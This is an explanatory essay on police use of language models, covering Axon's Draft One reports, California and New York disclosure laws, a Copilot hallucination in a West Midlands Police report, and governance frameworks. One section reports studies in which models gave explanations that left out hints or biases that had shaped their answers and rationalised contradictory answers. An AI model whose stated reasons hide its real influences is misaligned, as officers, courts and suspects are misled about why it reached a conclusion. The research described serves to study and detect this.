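A patient can also refuse a drug, or stop taking it if it does not help, but the man did not agree to the scan. As with the van, an error rate cannot show whether the software was right about him. That hardly matters for the bath-time photograph, because anyone can look at it, but it matters much more if the case depends on the software's estimate that a girl in another picture was 16 and not 18. Nobody can check that by eye, and a heat map over her face would not help. Prosecutors would need evidence that does not depend on the network, such as her identity or the date of the picture.

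## Language models in police reports and intelligence

Police forces use language models to draft reports, summarise case files and look things up. These models are trained on very large amounts of text and write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. People can instruct them in ordinary words to do many tasks. A classifier gives police a score that somebody else has to explain, whereas a language model will generate reasons in fluent English if an officer asks why it reached a conclusion.

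### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, also sells Draft One, which drafts police reports. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated it using police emails, software settings and Axon's manuals. The process has five steps:

1. An officer's body camera records an encounter.
2. A version of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the dialogue. It does not use the video.
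3. The narrative contains gaps in brackets, where the officer should add what she saw.
4. She edits the draft and signs a statement that she has reviewed it.
5. She copies the text into her report and closes the window, and the draft disappears.

Suppose an officer tells a man after a fight, "He says you pushed him and he hit his head." The man says "yeah" to show that he is listening. The software writes, "The suspect agreed that he had pushed the victim," and the officer signs the report without noticing the mistake. At the trial, the man's lawyer can play the recording and dispute what "yeah" meant. But she cannot show that the interpretation came from software rather than from an officer who heard his tone of voice, and a jury may trust the officer's impression.

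Axon chose not to keep the AI-generated drafts. One of its product managers told a police audience that storing them would "create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers don't have to save every version of a report they type themselves. Axon said in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have long saved only the final version.

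The comparison with typing is weak because a discarded draft that an officer typed herself contains only her own words, whereas a Draft One draft shows what the software contributed. Saving only the final version is also not a universal rule, since the code of practice on disclosure in England and Wales requires investigators to keep draft witness statements if their content differs from the final one.

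Draft One logs when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not what the software wrote. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports officers had written with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because staff could search for the sentence mentioning Draft One that must appear at the end of these reports. Axon already had its own list, and exported the data for a Colorado force that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

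EFF's conclusion that there is no meaningful way to audit the tool goes slightly too far, since a supervisor in Palm Beach could compare 50 reports drafted with it against the recordings. She would find the errors that officers had missed but not the ones they had corrected, so she could not tell how often the software was wrong or how carefully officers checked it.

Police spend a lot of time on paperwork, so it is understandable that they want such tools. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that supporters emphasise the time saved. In the evidence EFF collected, some forces reported savings and others none. A draft based on a recording may also be more accurate about who said what than a report written from memory at the end of a shift. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, still refuse police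 narratives written with AI, though they hope the technology will become reliable enough.

### Record-keeping laws in California and New York

In October 2025, California passed a law on AI-written police reports that took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares its terms with those of a New York bill that is still in committee. The California terms come from *California SB 524* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Smith Moses' *Police Must Reveal AI Use* includes the text of the New York bill.

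| | California law | New York bill A9253-A |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Tools that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any AI that aids an investigation, including face matching, risk scores and report drafting |
| Disclosure | The report must name each program and state that AI wrote all or part of it | The report must carry a disclaimer and, where technically feasible, mark the passages AI wrote |
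| Signature | The officer verifies that the facts are true and correct | The author certifies that they have reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First draft | Police keep it for as long as the final report | The same |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and what footage it used | Who used it, all changes after the first draft, and all source material |
| Enforcement | None in the section itself | The attorney general can sue, and residents can sue over some duties |

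California's law would help the man who said "yeah". If his lawyer obtains the first draft, she can show the jury that the software wrote the sentence and the officer did not change it. Under the law, a draft is also not an officer's statement, which seems to prevent lawyers from treating the software's words as the officer's own earlier account. EFF pointed out while the bill was before the legislature that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

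The law defines the first draft as the initial document that AI alone produces, which leaves a loophole. If an officer generates three drafts and uses the third, the force could apparently comply by keeping only the first. The law also does not require the audit trail to include the software version or its settings, and it does not apply when an officer asks a general chatbot to summarise a case file or check a fact.

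New York's bill would close most of these gaps. It would also require police to tell people they arrest which AI tools officers used in the investigation, and to disclose any later use within 20 days. The owner of the van in the image classifier example would learn that software had identified his model of van. However, residents could sue only to make a force publish its list of AI tools and adopt a policy. If police left the classifier out of the van owner's report, he would have to rely on the attorney general or the judge in his case.

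On 30 November 2026, two committees of the New York Assembly held a hearing on police use of AI. According to *Police use of AI in New York* (2026), Raymond Tierney, who leads the state's association of district attorneys, said AI helps investigators sort information and solve cases, and that prosecutors and their supervisors should remain responsible for decisions. Tyler Nims, from the attorney general's office, wanted police to disclose their AI tools and publish their policies. The two positions are compatible, but neither would ensure that police keep AI-written drafts of reports. *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026) reports that defence lawyers warned that undisclosed AI could threaten civil rights.

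Few other states have rules. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) names only Utah and California as states that recently regulated AI-written reports, and finds no consistent national framework. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that sponsors of new bills in New Jersey want to understand how police use AI before they decide on restrictions.

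### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the local safety advisory group, which includes the council, police and others, advised Villa not to give tickets to away fans. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report on the intelligence behind their advice. The report of 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other.

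In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, described what went wrong. Somebody at the force had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on a language model. An interviewee told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a plausible falsehood generated by a language model.

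It took 82 days for the force to tell MPs where the error came from:

- 24 October 2025: the safety advisory group received the report.
- December: the chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that the force had used AI and blamed "social media scraping", according to *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake*.
- 6 January 2026: he told MPs again that the force had not used AI. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he said the error came from a Google search.
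- 14 January: he apologised to MPs and named Copilot. He said he had learned of it the previous Friday.

The Home Secretary told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he left the force on 16 January. By September the police complaints body was investigating him and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's final report recommended that chief constables put robust checks on any intelligence produced with AI, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used it.

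The group had already given its advice when the false match appeared, so Copilot did not cause the original ban. But the group meant to use the written report to reconsider the ban. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and attributed none of them to AI. One was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. Another was that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. Cooke thought confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment.

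Inspectors also had trouble tracing evidence that came from people. They could not establish exactly what Dutch police had told the force in a video meeting, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes threw them away after writing them up in an email. If the force had kept the Copilot question and answer with the report, the chief constable could have read them before he spoke to MPs. A careful reader could also have caught the mistake on the day by looking up West Ham's results, but nobody did. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence team.

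### Frameworks for tools with one task

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this kind of failure is hard to prevent with the rules police now have. Those rules were developed around tools that do one thing, such as face matchers, whose errors can be counted in a laboratory. Under ALGO-CARE, for example, a police force is asked to justify a tool's error rates, which assumes that they can be calculated.

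A language model will attempt almost any task an officer can describe, so testing it on one task shows little about how it will do on another. Its output is often prose, which makes errors and bias harder to count. A summary can mislead by leaving out an alibi even if every sentence in it is true, and a model might describe one man as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour.

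Relins and Birks are also sceptical of human review. An officer who gets a risk score can add information that the tool did not have, but an analyst who gets a summary of 5,000 pages can check it properly only by reading all 5,000, which makes the summary unnecessary. They conclude that police should prefer single-purpose tools where these would work. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks. They also want an independent regulator to decide when the evidence is good enough.

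The argument is strongest for a general assistant like Copilot, because nobody can list in advance everything that officers might ask it. It is weaker for Draft One. A force could take 200 recordings, have two people agree on the facts in each, and count how often the software invents, omits or misattributes one. They would sometimes disagree about which facts matter, but the force would still get a useful error rate for that version of the software. Relins and Birks reply that a product built on a general model inherits its faults, however narrow the product's purpose. That is a good reason to test each product, but it doesn't show that testing is impossible. They also say that the evidence needed to end the pause is achievable.

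### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A model that rates a suspect as dangerous can also write a justification, which an officer may take for the reasoning behind the rating. Relins and Birks also say the model produces this justification the same way it produces any other text, so it may be only a plausible story. They cite experiments in which researchers change a detail of a question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions the detail when it does.

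In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with biased prompts. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

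Newer models explain their reasoning more faithfully, but how much more depends on the test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two and checked whether the models argued for contradictory answers. The rate of such rationalisations was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

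The same Claude model therefore looks almost perfectly honest in one experiment but mostly omits its influences in the other. The two tests measure different things, since a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. Suppliers have since replaced all these models, so the rates for the ones police use now could be better or worse.

The experiment with hints is closer to police work, because officers often put their suspicions in the question. Suppose a detective pastes in a case file and types, "I think it was the ex-boyfriend. Who is the most likely suspect?" The model names the ex-boyfriend and cites a phone call and a witness. Both details may be accurate, but the model might have named him only because she did. Asking the model why it chose him would not settle this. A much better test would be to run the same file again without her first sentence, perhaps 20 times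 because answers vary.

### What police can store and check

That test is possible only if the force has kept her question, and storing it is easy. A page of text takes up about 3,000 bytes, so 100,000 one-page drafts would need about 300 megabytes, probably less than an hour of body-camera video. Ordinary word processors can highlight the changes between a first draft and a final report. Mark43, another supplier of report-writing software, keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity, according to Stateline. Axon could have kept the drafts in Draft One but chose not to.

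In this respect, language models are easier to trace than the deep networks used for face matching, although they are also deep networks, and much larger. Their weights are no more informative, but people often don't need them. The jury in the fight case needs to know whether the man agreed that he pushed someone, and the recording is the best evidence of that. How much this helps depends on the task.

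| What the model wrote | What a checker can compare it with | How hard the check is |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a past football match | A list of results | A minute's work |
| A report of an arrest | The recording, and the officer's memory | About as long as the recording |
| A summary of a 5,000-page case file | The file | Quick for each stated fact, very slow for omissions |
| An opinion that a suspect is dangerous | Nothing, at the time | Impossible until later, if at all |

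For the first two, a stored draft and its sources can give a suspect most of what they would want from an explanation. The officer's memory is a less independent check on the draft than it seems, because she may come to remember the encounter as the draft describes it. She could avoid this by dictating a short account before reading the draft.

The stored text alone is little help in showing how a particular fact affected the model's output. A force could test this by changing the fact and running the model again, as it could with HART, but it would need the prompt, the settings and the same version of the model. California's law does not require the force to keep any of these. Forces usually rent the model from a supplier, who may withdraw that version within a year or two. A contract could require the supplier to keep old versions available until any trial is over.

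Record-keeping laws also work only if officers use the approved tool. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (October 2026) reported that the police complaints body was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective over his alleged use of Copilot in criminal cases. If the force still has his prompts, investigators can see whether he asked Copilot to tidy up his notes or to decide what should happen to a suspect. Otherwise, they may have to rely on his account.
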